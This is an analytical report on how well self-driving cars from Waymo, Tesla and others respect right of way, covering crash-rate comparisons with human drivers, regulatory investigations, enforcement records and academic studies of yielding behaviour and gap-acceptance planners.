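| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
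|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection, injury reported | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Vehicles at an intersection, airbag deployed | 241 | 12 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Vehicles side by side, injury reported | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Rear-end, injury reported | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over 271.3 million miles, or about one every 18 million miles. The estimate for human drivers is one every 670,000 miles.

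Both figures include crashes at traffic lights and count vehicles whether or not their drivers were to blame, so neither is a rate of failing to yield. The human benchmark counts both vehicles when two human drivers collide at a junction, and usually one of the drivers should have waited. So about half of the 404, or about 200, would be drivers who failed to yield or ran a light, and the rest would be drivers whom somebody else hit or cut off.

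A driver who always yielded but otherwise reacted like an average person would still be in about 200 of these crashes over the same miles, because other people would keep pulling out. Waymo's cars were in 15, so they must avoid most of the crashes that other drivers' failures to yield would cause an average driver. Autoware, the open-source system in the Michigan simulations, was very bad at this.

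The count also gives an upper limit on the harm done by Waymo's own failures to yield. Even if its cars had been at fault in all 15 intersection crashes, that would be one injury crash per 18 million miles, compared with about one per 1.3 million for human drivers at fault. This limit could be too low, since the table may list a crash caused by a bad merge as a side-by-side or rear-end crash. But even if Waymo's cars had been at fault in all of their injury crashes of every type, the rate would be 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

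### Objections to the benchmark

The benchmark for human drivers is based on police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo therefore raises the benchmark for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. This adjustment explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Without it, the number of expected crashes would fall from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 would still be 95% fewer. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show nearly the same reduction.

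A second complaint is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so a car could beat it without driving as well as a sober and attentive person. Waymo replies that it's measuring its effect on the traffic that exists, and that sober drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are reasonable, but the size of the gap allows a partial comparison with sober drivers. Human drivers would have had 27 times as many injury crashes at intersections as Waymo. For sober drivers to match Waymo, impaired ones would have to account for 26 of every 27 of those crashes, which is not believable. Sober drivers surely do better than the benchmark, though, so Waymo's advantage over them is smaller than 96%.

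Newer cars have better safety equipment, which may also make comparisons with human drivers too favorable to Waymo. To address this, Waymo cites work with the insurer Swiss Re on third-party claims over about 25 million miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo's had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims also come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because an insurer's payment to a third party depends on who was liable. Waymo cites the Swiss Re results when explaining why it doesn't publish who was at fault, which it calls a legal determination.

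Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by how much its own cars drive in each neighbourhood. It can't do the same for the time of day because the available mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison could be biased for or against Waymo, depending on when its cars are busiest.

Some of Waymo's cars are also empty, on their way to a rider or a depot, so they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Since the reduction in airbag deployments at intersections is 95%, empty cars can't explain much of it.

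The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, which matters more for right of way than for safety in general. If a Waymo car pulled out of a side street, and a driver on the main road swerved to miss it and hit a parked truck, the company might have to report the crash to NHTSA because of its car's alleged part in it. The crash would still not appear among the 15. Waymo's reason is sound, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles, and counting them on only one side would be unfair. Both sides of the comparison therefore omit one of the ways in which a failure to yield hurts people.

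The published rate also combines data from every software release. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group for a statistical test. But a single release can introduce a right-of-way fault, as happened with the school-bus fault in August 2025, and that would barely change an average over several years.

Waymo's own researchers produced all of these comparisons, so they deserve scrutiny. However, a federal order requires operators to report the underlying crashes, and Waymo publishes the list of cases, the miles and the benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. I am less concerned about the arithmetic than about how widely the results apply, since they cover only one company's cars. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praised the data release and hoped that other companies would do the same.

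### Why disengagements mislead

A disengagement occurs when a car under test leaves automated mode, either because the supervising driver takes over or because the software hands back control. For years, California made companies report these events and their test miles, and newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The figure seems useful for studying yielding, since a supervisor may brake to prevent a violation when the car starts to pull out in front of a van.

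The rate of driver takeovers depends on the supervising driver as much as on the software. Suppose two companies test the same software on the same streets, and in 10,000 miles at each company it starts to pull out wrongly ten times. One company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 50 times, including all ten times the software is wrong. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and they take over four times, while other motorists brake to avoid the car the other six times. The more careful company's software then appears more than ten times worse. A company can also lower its rate by moving its tests to empty suburban roads.

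Safety drivers distort crash records in the other direction. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examines 145 crashes in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 18% of them, the automated mode had ended just before impact. The paper points out that when a safety driver takes over and prevents a crash, there is no crash report. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* found a disengagement in 24% of its older cases and gives a similar warning about its crash rates, which were 15 per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, compared with about 4.4 for passenger cars nationally. Supervision makes the software look better than it is, but the duty to report every scrape makes it look worse, and the rates don't show which effect is larger.

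Learning from a disengagement requires estimating what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo's engineers did this by replaying each event in simulation, and ten of the 11 collisions in the group described above were found only that way. The results depend on assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted, which makes yielding hard to simulate. The method also has fewer events to replay as driverless taxis replace supervised cars, because a car with no supervisor produces no takeovers.

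### The investigation of Tesla

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a supervised driver assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles have the system. The agency started from 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints from owners and the rest were crash reports and news stories. The reports described 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

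Twenty-five reports concern running or misreading red lights, 22 concern driving into an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way onto a road, and 11 concern going straight from a turning lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints allege more than one violation, so the figures may overlap. None of the categories covers failing to yield at a junction without lights, but the agency may consider other violations if it receives reports of them.

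That absence is weak evidence that Teslas yield well, because owners are probably more likely to complain about violations that are flagrant and easy to describe. An owner whose car drives through a red light knows at once that it broke the law, but owners see human drivers pull out a little close to other vehicles all the time.

Reports are better at revealing a defect than at measuring how often it occurs. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action there. A handful of reports was enough to find the problem, but the total depends on who happens to live near an intersection that the cars handle badly, so dividing it by the number of cars or miles would not give a meaningful rate.

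In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked for the miles driven each month with the system engaged and not engaged, which the public doesn't have and would need to calculate a violation rate. For every crash, it also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Supervising drivers prevent some violations, so a rate based on the rest would reflect both the software and the driver.

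The request covers traffic signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings. It would include a Tesla that ignored a stop sign. It might not include one that stopped properly at the sign and then pulled out in front of someone, because the car would have stopped as instructed and NHTSA's definition of the defect doesn't explicitly mention yielding to other traffic.

The investigation was still at its preliminary stage in March 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three NHTSA investigations into the system. That month the agency upgraded another of the three, on crashes in poor visibility, which is easy to confuse with this one in news reports. In October 2026 NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis, a different product, speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petition does not mention yielding.

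### What the police and the cities write down

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it with the car's registration papers or hand it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.

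An officer who believes the car's driving created a danger of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses either deadline risks having its driverless permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix, as the Miami Herald reports.

These notices could become the best public record of failures to yield, because officers can issue them even when nobody has crashed. An officer could issue one when a robotaxi cuts off a pedestrian in a crosswalk, for example, and it might well be marked as a priority. There doesn't seem to be a public tally of the notices yet, either in total or by type of violation. Even a tally would be an imperfect measure, because officers see only a small part of the driving in a city, and a rise in notices could reflect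 more violations, more robotaxis or more police enforcement.

The notices also depend on the company passing them on, and they cover only driverless cars. When a Tesla owner using driver assistance fails to yield, the owner gets the ticket as the driver, and the ticket may not show that software was steering.

San Francisco's large count of Waymo tickets doesn't measure right-of-way violations, because all of the tickets were for parking. The city issued 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Herger (2026) reports that 2,038 of these 8,309 tickets were for stopping in transit zones, and that the next most common reasons included parking in prohibited spaces, double parking and blocking bike lanes. The title of Herger's article, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*,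 could mislead readers into thinking the tickets were for moving violations.

The count shows how enforcement shapes the record. An illegally parked car stays in place while someone writes the ticket, and the ticket goes to the vehicle, so the lack of a driver doesn't matter. A failure to yield is over in about three seconds. A city's records could therefore consist almost entirely of parking violations even if failures to yield were far more common.

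School-bus violations are an exception, because the school district in Austin, Texas, was counting them. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus violations on 17 October 2025, it knew of one incident, from a media report in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that other such incidents had very probably happened already, which proved correct. By 5 December, Austin's school district alone had issued 20 citations to Waymo, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Known violations thus rose from one to more than 20 in seven weeks, mostly because people had looked for them. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in that time, so the rate of violations is unknown.

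Incidents in which cars stop when they should go are undercounted in the same way. A California State Assembly analysis quotes San Francisco's view that reports of driverless cars blocking lanes probably covered only a fraction of the actual incidents. Most reports came in late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stopped car.

Regulators don't wait for data on how often a fault occurs before they act. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A few well-documented incidents were enough to show an unacceptable fault, however often it occurred.

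### Stepping out in front of the cars

A person can measure yielding directly by crossing the road in front of self-driving cars and counting how many stop. Journalists have done this at crosswalks, including some from The Washington Post in 2024. Such a test shows how many times a car had to yield, which no official record does.

A reporter's test covers too few crossings to give a precise failure rate. If three cars out of ten failed to stop, the true share at that crossing could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If none of 100 failed, the true share could still be as high as 3 or 4%. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 crossings, a tester would need about 3,000 crossings without a failure, which would be hard for a reporter to do.

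California's crosswalk statute also doesn't mention pedestrians at the kerb, so a tester who counts every car that passes while she waits there will record more violations than one who counts only after stepping into the road. If she steps out when a car is already very close, she may be breaking the law herself. A fair test needs video showing where her feet were and how far away the car was when she moved, and a comparison with human drivers at the same crossing on the same day. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether a violation rate of three in ten is far worse than usual for the neighbourhood or somewhat better.

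### From crashes to violations

Waymo's crash record can't be converted into a violation rate, because a violation rarely ends in a crash. If Waymo's cars had to yield once a mile and failed to do so once in 10,000 times, they would commit about 27,000 violations over 271.3 million miles. Their 15 injury crashes at intersections are compatible with that number, but also with 2,700 or 270,000, depending on how often the other person brakes in time. No public source gives that proportion.

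There is also no good estimate of how often human drivers violate right of way, although police data give a good estimate of how often they crash at intersections. In drone recordings of two German junctions, almost all drivers respected priority, but that could mean one failure in 50 or one in 5,000. Two junctions with priority signs also don't represent the streets of Phoenix or San Francisco.

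Waymo's cars have about 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. The only violations anyone has counted systematically are those involving school buses in Austin, where the 20 citations are a minimum for one city over part of one autumn. No defensible rate exists today for failures to yield at stop signs, roundabouts, merges and crosswalks, whether for Waymo, Tesla or any other company. The companies own the recordings that could be used to calculate one.

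## Do hesitant or assertive self-driving cars cause conflicts of their own?

A self-driving car can obey every priority rule and still cause conflicts if the people around it can't predict what it will do. It may surprise the driver behind it by stopping halfway through a turn, or go promptly when another driver expected it to wait.

In 2009, one of Google's test cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they never did. *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015) reported the incident in The New York Times, and ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* summarises it. Google responded by having the car inch forward, as people do, to show that it was taking its turn. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked with Google's team, told The Robot Report that drivers who don't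 assert their right of way at a four-way stop usually lose it, even to people who arrived later.

By 2015, Google was changing how its cars drove more generally. Groden's *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (2015) quotes Chris Urmson, who led the project, calling the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had hit them from behind in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reports that a Mountain View police officer pulled over one of Google's cars for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. He warned the engineers on board but didn't write a ticket.

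Inching forward can confuse the driver behind. In November 2015, a Google Lexus stopped at a red light before turning right, then crept forward to get a better view. The driver behind started rolling too and hit it at 4 mph. Drivers on the cross street can take the creeping as a sign that the car is about to go, but the driver behind may think it has already gone.

### Encounters at all-way stops

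*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of automated and human driving at these junctions. It uses about 570 hours of recordings from Waymo's cars in six cities and more than 1,000 hours from Lyft's in Palo Alto, California. It includes only intersections with a stop sign on every approach, and only pairs of vehicles that passed through the same spot less than 10 seconds apart. At least one vehicle in each pair had to change speed by more than 3 metres per second.

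This left 1,185 crossing conflicts, in which the two vehicles exited the junction in different lanes, and 1,424 merging conflicts, in which they ended up in the same lane. The table shows the averages for crossing conflicts. Required braking is the highest deceleration the second vehicle would have needed at any moment to stop before the point where the paths met.

| Recordings | First to cross | Second to cross | PET | Lowest TTC | Required braking | Speed of second vehicle at crossing point |
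|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | human | human | 4.1 s | 5.1 s | 0.53 m/s² | 6.5 m/s |
| Waymo | human | automated | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 0.39 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |
| Waymo | automated | human | 3.8 s | 4.5 s | 0.69 m/s² | 6.0 m/s |
| Lyft | human | human | 4.7 s | 4.7 s | 0.61 m/s² | 5.9 m/s |
| Lyft | human | automated | 7.4 s | 4.8 s | 0.65 m/s² | 5.2 m/s |
| Lyft | automated | human | 3.9 s | 3.9 s | 0.88 m/s² | 6.4 m/s |

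The automated cars were cautious when they went second. A Lyft car left the crossing point empty for 7.4 seconds after a human driver had cleared it, 2.7 seconds longer than another human driver would have. Waymo's cars waited just over a second longer than human drivers. The automated cars also left longer gaps when merging, with an average PET of 7.1 seconds for Lyft's cars and 4.7 for Waymo's, compared with 4.6 and 4.0 for human drivers in the same recordings.

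When the automated car went first, the human driver behind it usually had less time to spare and needed to brake harder than behind another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell whether the automated car was yielding or going, so they slowed down late. If so, cautious cars can create risks for other drivers even while keeping large safety margins themselves.

The evidence for that reading is thin. The highest average in the table, 0.88 m/s², is gentle braking, below the 1 m/s² at which the German rule-checking program counts a driver as having braked. The recordings also can't show whether anyone was surprised. Rahmani and colleagues treat required braking as a sign of a selfish first driver too, so the same figures could mean that the automated cars were pushy, or that people trusted them to clear the junction quickly. Confused drivers might be expected to vary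 more in their timing behind automated cars. In the Lyft recordings they varied less, with a standard deviation in PET of 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 behind human-driven cars, though their acceleration was more erratic.

The study also treats every approach to an all-way stop as having equal priority and doesn't record who arrived first. Its data therefore can't show whether an automated car that went first had the right of way, which matters for a claim about cars that obey the rules.

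Cautious self-driving cars can slow traffic even when they don't surprise other drivers. In *Modeling Autonomous Driving Systems-Equipped Vehicle Interactions With Traffic Signs*, Wang, Li and colleagues fitted a traffic model to Waymo recordings and simulated a road network in Athens, Georgia, with yield signs, stop signs and an all-way stop. When a large share of the cars were automated, speeds fell by 25–30% and conflicts by 60%. However, the simulated drivers follow formulas, so the results leave out any conflicts caused by people misreading a hesitant car.

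### Rear-end crashes during turns

If hesitation misleads people, it should show up in crash reports. In *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, a study funded by the US Department of Transportation, Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) examined 555 crashes of Cruise and Waymo cars from 2014 to 2023. They turned the company's written account of each crash into a sequence of events, such as "turns right, stops, yields, second car makes contact". They then grouped similar sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. They did the same for 39,270 human-driver crashes from a national sample.

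Of the 555 crashes, 76 were in the two groups involving turns. Another vehicle hit the automated car from behind in 89% of the right-turn group and 83% of the left-turn group. Human drivers' turning crashes were mostly angle collisions with a vehicle coming from another direction (61% for right turns and 69% for left turns). In one account, a Waymo car started moving on a green light, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and the car behind hit it at about 5 mph. Andriola and colleagues conclude that the automated cars' "hesitation/caution" violated other drivers' expectations.

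That's plausible, since a driver waiting to turn may be watching for a gap in traffic and assume that the car ahead has left, but the evidence is weak. The report concedes that the narratives "do not provide information regarding the AV's hesitation" or how people responded to it. The companies wrote them, and a company whose car has been hit from behind has an interest in describing it as yielding. In the Waymo example, the car had to give way to oncoming traffic, and a human driver who did so might also have been hit.

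Differences in reporting also distort the comparison, since human drivers seldom report the minor scrapes that self-driving car companies must. Suppose human drivers had 100 angle collisions and 100 gentle rear-end bumps while turning, and police recorded all of the collisions but only 20 of the bumps. Angle collisions would make up 83% of the recorded crashes but only half of the actual ones. If automated cars drove the same way, their companies would report all 200 crashes, and the cars would appear far more prone to being hit from behind. The study has no count of turns, so it can't show how much of the difference would remain after correcting for underreporting.

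Turning crashes have become a smaller share of the total in recent years, which Andriola and colleagues think may be due to better software. They also found that in a group of 36 crashes where paths crossed, the most common sequence was another driver running a stop sign or red light and hitting the automated car.

### How people yield

Whether a car seems hesitant depends on what people are used to. In *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection*, Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) measured how drivers yield, using overhead recordings of a zebra crossing in Aachen, Germany. The 63 drivers who yielded to pedestrians began slowing 43 metres away, from an average speed of 8.0 metres per second. About 7 seconds later, they were 7.6 metres away and moving at 1.3 metres per second.

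A car that kept its speed and then braked at 3 m/s² could stop in the same place, but it wouldn't start braking until it was 18 metres from the crossing. The pedestrian would be about as safe, but would have to wait another three seconds to see that the car was yielding.

Slowing down alone isn't a clear sign that a driver will yield. The crossing is next to an intersection, and drivers who met nobody there still slowed from 8.5 to 5.3 metres per second. By contrast, drivers who yielded kept slowing, almost to a standstill.

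People also yield when they don't have to. Nine of the Aachen drivers slowed for cyclists riding over the zebra crossing, where German law gives priority to people on foot. They braked about half as hard as drivers did for pedestrians and took 8 seconds to slow down. Nine is too few to generalise from, and the sample includes only drivers who yielded, so it doesn't show how often drivers do this.

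### What "socially compliant" means

A car is socially compliant if it drives lawfully and in a way that other road users expect and can understand. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) reviews the field and proposes a framework for building such cars. The law and other drivers' expectations can conflict. Rolling through an empty all-way stop is normal but illegal. When two cars reach the stop at the same time, the one on the right may legally go first, but in some places this is slightly rude.

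*Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) defines yielding as the outcome of an encounter in which a driver or a pedestrian has to adjust to the other, without mentioning who legally had priority.

Studies often measure social compliance by how closely a car resembles human drivers. By that standard, Waymo's cars did better than Lyft's in the all-way-stop recordings, because their speeds and acceleration were closer to those of people. Other measures, such as required braking and time advantage, capture how much a car imposes on others. Time advantage compares when each vehicle would arrive if both kept their current speed. A car that was due to arrive second but went first may have pushed in.

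Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, instead study how other drivers respond to automated vehicles. They fit a formula that predicts how hard a person will brake or accelerate from both vehicles' movements over the last few seconds. If the formula differs between two styles of automated driving, the style affects how people respond.

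Driving like a human is a poor goal by itself, because a car that copied people perfectly would also copy their rolling stops. Measures of how much a car imposes on others are closer to the legal idea of failing to yield. But neither kind of measure shows whether other people correctly predicted what the car would do, which is what the original complaint is about. A direct test would be to pause a video just before two cars meet and ask viewers which one will go first.

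### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

In late 2025, Katherine Bindley of The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had become less polite, a change she described to NPR in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). At first, a Waymo car always let the other driver go when the two tied at a four-way stop. By the time of her report, a Waymo car in San Francisco that reached the stop first was more likely to take its turn. People had also seen the cars change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno had pulled one over for an illegal U-turn.

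Waymo told Bindley that it had deliberately made the cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. It denied programming them to bend the rules. Its argument gained some support less than two weeks after the interview, when its cars held up traffic during the San Francisco blackout.

Critics think Waymo is giving up part of what made its cars safe by making them drive more aggressively. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre and quotes a comparison to "an aggressive, New York taxi driver". Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services.

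These complaints mix different kinds of behaviour. A car that arrives first and goes first is using its priority, even if people had got used to it waiting. An illegal U-turn is wrong however the car usually drives. For right of way, it matters most whether the cars now also go when someone else has priority, and none of these accounts gives a count of such cases.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers at intersections was as large in the crash figures up to June 2026 as in those up to January 2025, which is somewhat reassuring. A large increase in crashes after the change would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

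### Will people take advantage of a car that always yields?

If a self-driving car always stops for anyone in its path, people who learn this can step or drive in front of it without risk, even when it has priority. On a busy street, the car might hardly move. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call this the Freezing Robot Problem and model it as a series of games of chicken, in which each side decides whether to slow down or keep going.

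As a simplified example, suppose that waiting for the car delays a pedestrian by 2 seconds and that she considers a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds, the value Soni and Fox gave their vehicle. If the car fails to yield with probability p, her average loss from pushing in is equivalent to 100 × p seconds. When p is zero, she should always push in. When p is 2%, her average loss is 2 seconds, the same as waiting, so a small risk that the car won't yield removes the advantage of pushing in.

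But the threat works only if the car sometimes carries it out, and no priority rule allows a driver to hit a pedestrian who hasn't moved out of the way. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people might be enough, but that would still frighten them and might count as endangering them.

The test of the model used a small vehicle that moved at 0.2 metres per second. Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of it 20 times, taking small steps to move slowly too. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the contested moments. This isn't a natural rate, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, and the vehicle didn't always yield.

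More tellingly, the experimenter riding in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested whether he would stop it, and that they wouldn't have been so aggressive if he hadn't been there to do so. These incidents fit the argument's prediction, though three are too few to prove much.

Broaddus and colleagues used data from 50 drivers who met automated cars at a crossing with yield signs in a virtual-reality simulator. The automated car matched the driver's approach speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It was programmed either to always yield, to never yield or to imitate human drivers. The table shows how often the human went first, excluding a layout in which priority was ambiguous.

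| Automated car's style | Human went first when the automated car had priority | Human went first when the human had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 |

When the car always yielded, priority made little difference: the human went first 72% of the time without it and 81% with it. When the car imitated people, priority mattered more, and the human went first 45% of the time without it and 69% with it. The car that never yielded went first in 70 of the 74 runs in which it should have waited, so pushing in worked far better for the car than for the people. In one layout, drivers sped up as that car passed, apparently expecting it to be out of their way soon, so a car can be predictable and still violate the right of way.

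These results don't quite show that drivers exploit the car's caution. The always-yielding car stopped by design, and California law allows a driver to go first when another car stops to let them. In 21 of 75 runs, the human still let the car go first when it had priority. Evidence of exploitation would be people pushing in more often as they learned how the car behaved, but the study doesn't report changes over time.

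*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which participants engaged in "right-of-way bullying" of a self-driving car. A car that adapted its driving to punish this had fewer repeat offenders. But the driving scenario was simplified, and bullying a car on a screen carries no risk of injury.

The evidence from real roads is mixed. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around human-driven ones. At the all-way stops, human drivers who were due to arrive second went first more often against Lyft's cars than against Waymo's, which Rahmani and colleagues see as people taking advantage of the more timid car. However, Lyft's cars had to brake about as hard as human drivers in the same position (0.65 and 0.61 m/s²), so people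 don't seem to have cut them off much more sharply than they cut off each other.

Research on how closely people follow automated cars has raised similar doubts. In one experiment that Rahmani and colleagues cite, only drivers who trusted the technology followed more closely. Another paper argues that some of the apparent change comes from biases in the data that automated cars collect.

The argument that a deferential car loses a few seconds at many junctions fits both Templeton's remark about four-way stops and Waymo's decision to have its cars take their turn. The more extreme claim that such cars barely move doesn't fit the 400,000 rides a week that Broaddus and colleagues report for Waymo.

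## Can explicit rules and safety margins prevent violations?

Engineers can program a planner with explicit rules for yielding, so that the car works out who has priority and enters the intersection only with enough time or distance to spare. Planners built this way do well in simulators that supply the exact position of every car. On real roads, they also depend on sensors detecting other cars in time and on other drivers behaving roughly as the rules assume.

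### Choosing a gap

The simplest rule compares the time until the next priority vehicle arrives with a threshold. Take a car that needs 4.0 seconds to pull out and clear the conflict zone. A 4-second threshold leaves it no margin, and each extra second on the threshold adds a second of margin. It also adds waiting time. If priority traffic arrives at random, at q vehicles per second, a car with threshold T waits on average

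(e^(qT) − 1 − qT) ÷ q seconds

| Threshold | Margin | Average wait, 600 vehicles an hour | Average wait, 1,200 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | none | 1.7 s | 4.4 s |
| 5 s | 1 s | 2.8 s | 7.9 s |
| 7.8 s | 3.8 s | 8.2 s | 30 s |
| 11 s | 7 s | 21 s | 103 s |

On the busier road, raising the threshold from 5 to 11 seconds lengthens the wait at every crossing by more than a minute and a half. But a short threshold leaves little room for measurement error. Suppose the car accepts a 5-second gap because its sensors measure the next vehicle as 70 metres away and approaching at 14 metres per second. If that vehicle is actually travelling at 17 metres per second, it arrives after 4.1 seconds, a tenth of a second after the car has cleared its path.

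Engineers can also base the threshold on how people drive. Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, used public traffic cameras to record more than 5,000 decisions to accept or reject a gap at a left turn in Jackson, Wyoming, and more than 22,000 at a roundabout. The left turn has a flashing yellow signal, so drivers must yield to oncoming traffic. They aimed for an automated car that was statistically indistinguishable from local drivers.

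At the left turn, distance predicted the drivers' choices better than time, although Peng and colleagues had expected time to predict them best. A model using only the distance to the oncoming car got 89.8% of the choices right, compared with 83.3% for one using only the time. At roundabouts the two models did equally well. Peng and colleagues suggest that drivers can judge the speed of a car that crosses their field of view, but not of one that comes straight at them and only looks larger.

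If that explanation is right, a self-driving car shouldn't copy the left-turning drivers too closely. A 60-metre gap lasts 4.3 seconds if the oncoming car is going 50 km/h, but 2.7 seconds at 80 km/h. Drivers who judge by distance will accept both, but a car with radar can measure the difference. Snow also made no noticeable difference to the gaps drivers accepted, although tyres grip less on it. The study covers one left turn, in daylight only, so a threshold fitted to it may not work elsewhere.

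### What 87% success means

In *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving*, Gulzar, Muhammad and Muhammad added a gap rule to an early version of the open-source driving software Autoware. When a yield line comes up on the car's route, the software lists nearby vehicles, then drops those in the car's own lane and those whose paths cross the car's path before the line. For each remaining vehicle, it estimates when that vehicle and the car would each reach the point where their paths meet. If the two times are less than 11 seconds apart and the vehicles would come too close, the car stops at the line.

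The 11 seconds is how long the car takes to stop from 40 km/h when braking gently, at 1 m/s². The team then tested the rule in four stages, each closer to real traffic.

| Test | Roundabout | Turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car and traffic | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Real car, virtual traffic, empty car park | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Real car, one real vehicle, same car park | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
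| Recorded street traffic, software not in control | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The paper's abstract reports 87% success on real data. That figure matches only the roundabout results, where the software succeeded in 21 of 24 runs. At the turn it succeeded in 7 of 24, for a combined success rate of 58%.

Gulzar and colleagues blame the sensors, not the rule. In one run, the software that groups laser points into objects missed the approaching car even within 60 metres. The radar covers only 10 degrees to either side, and a bend in the road put the car outside that range. Traffic at 40 km/h covers 122 metres in 11 seconds, so an 11-second threshold is useful only if the self-driving car can detect vehicles at that distance. If it first detects a vehicle at 60 metres, it has 5.4 seconds left, regardless of the threshold.

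The proposed remedy is better detection, or a slower approach to give the sensors more time to find people. The rule may be sound, but 144 perfect simulated runs could not have revealed the detection problem because the simulator gave the software everyone's position.

### Deciding who has to wait

A threshold helps only if the car can detect that it has to yield. Karimi and Duggirala, in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, wrote a program that determines this from the California driver handbook. They translated only the handbook's right-of-way rules for junctions without stop or yield signs into logical formulas, which take about 150 lines of code. The program requires a car to yield to a vehicle already in the junction, one that arrived earlier, one on the right that arrived at the same time, and, at a T-junction, traffic on the through road.

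To apply these rules, the program needs definitions that the handbook lacks. A vehicle "arrives" when it touches a box that covers, in one example, the last 4 metres before the junction. A road is "on the right" if it is at an angle of 30 to 150 degrees from the driver's own. A car yields to another inside the junction by stopping, but only if the other car still occupies a lane that overlaps the one the first car will take. So two cars going straight in opposite directions can cross at the same time.

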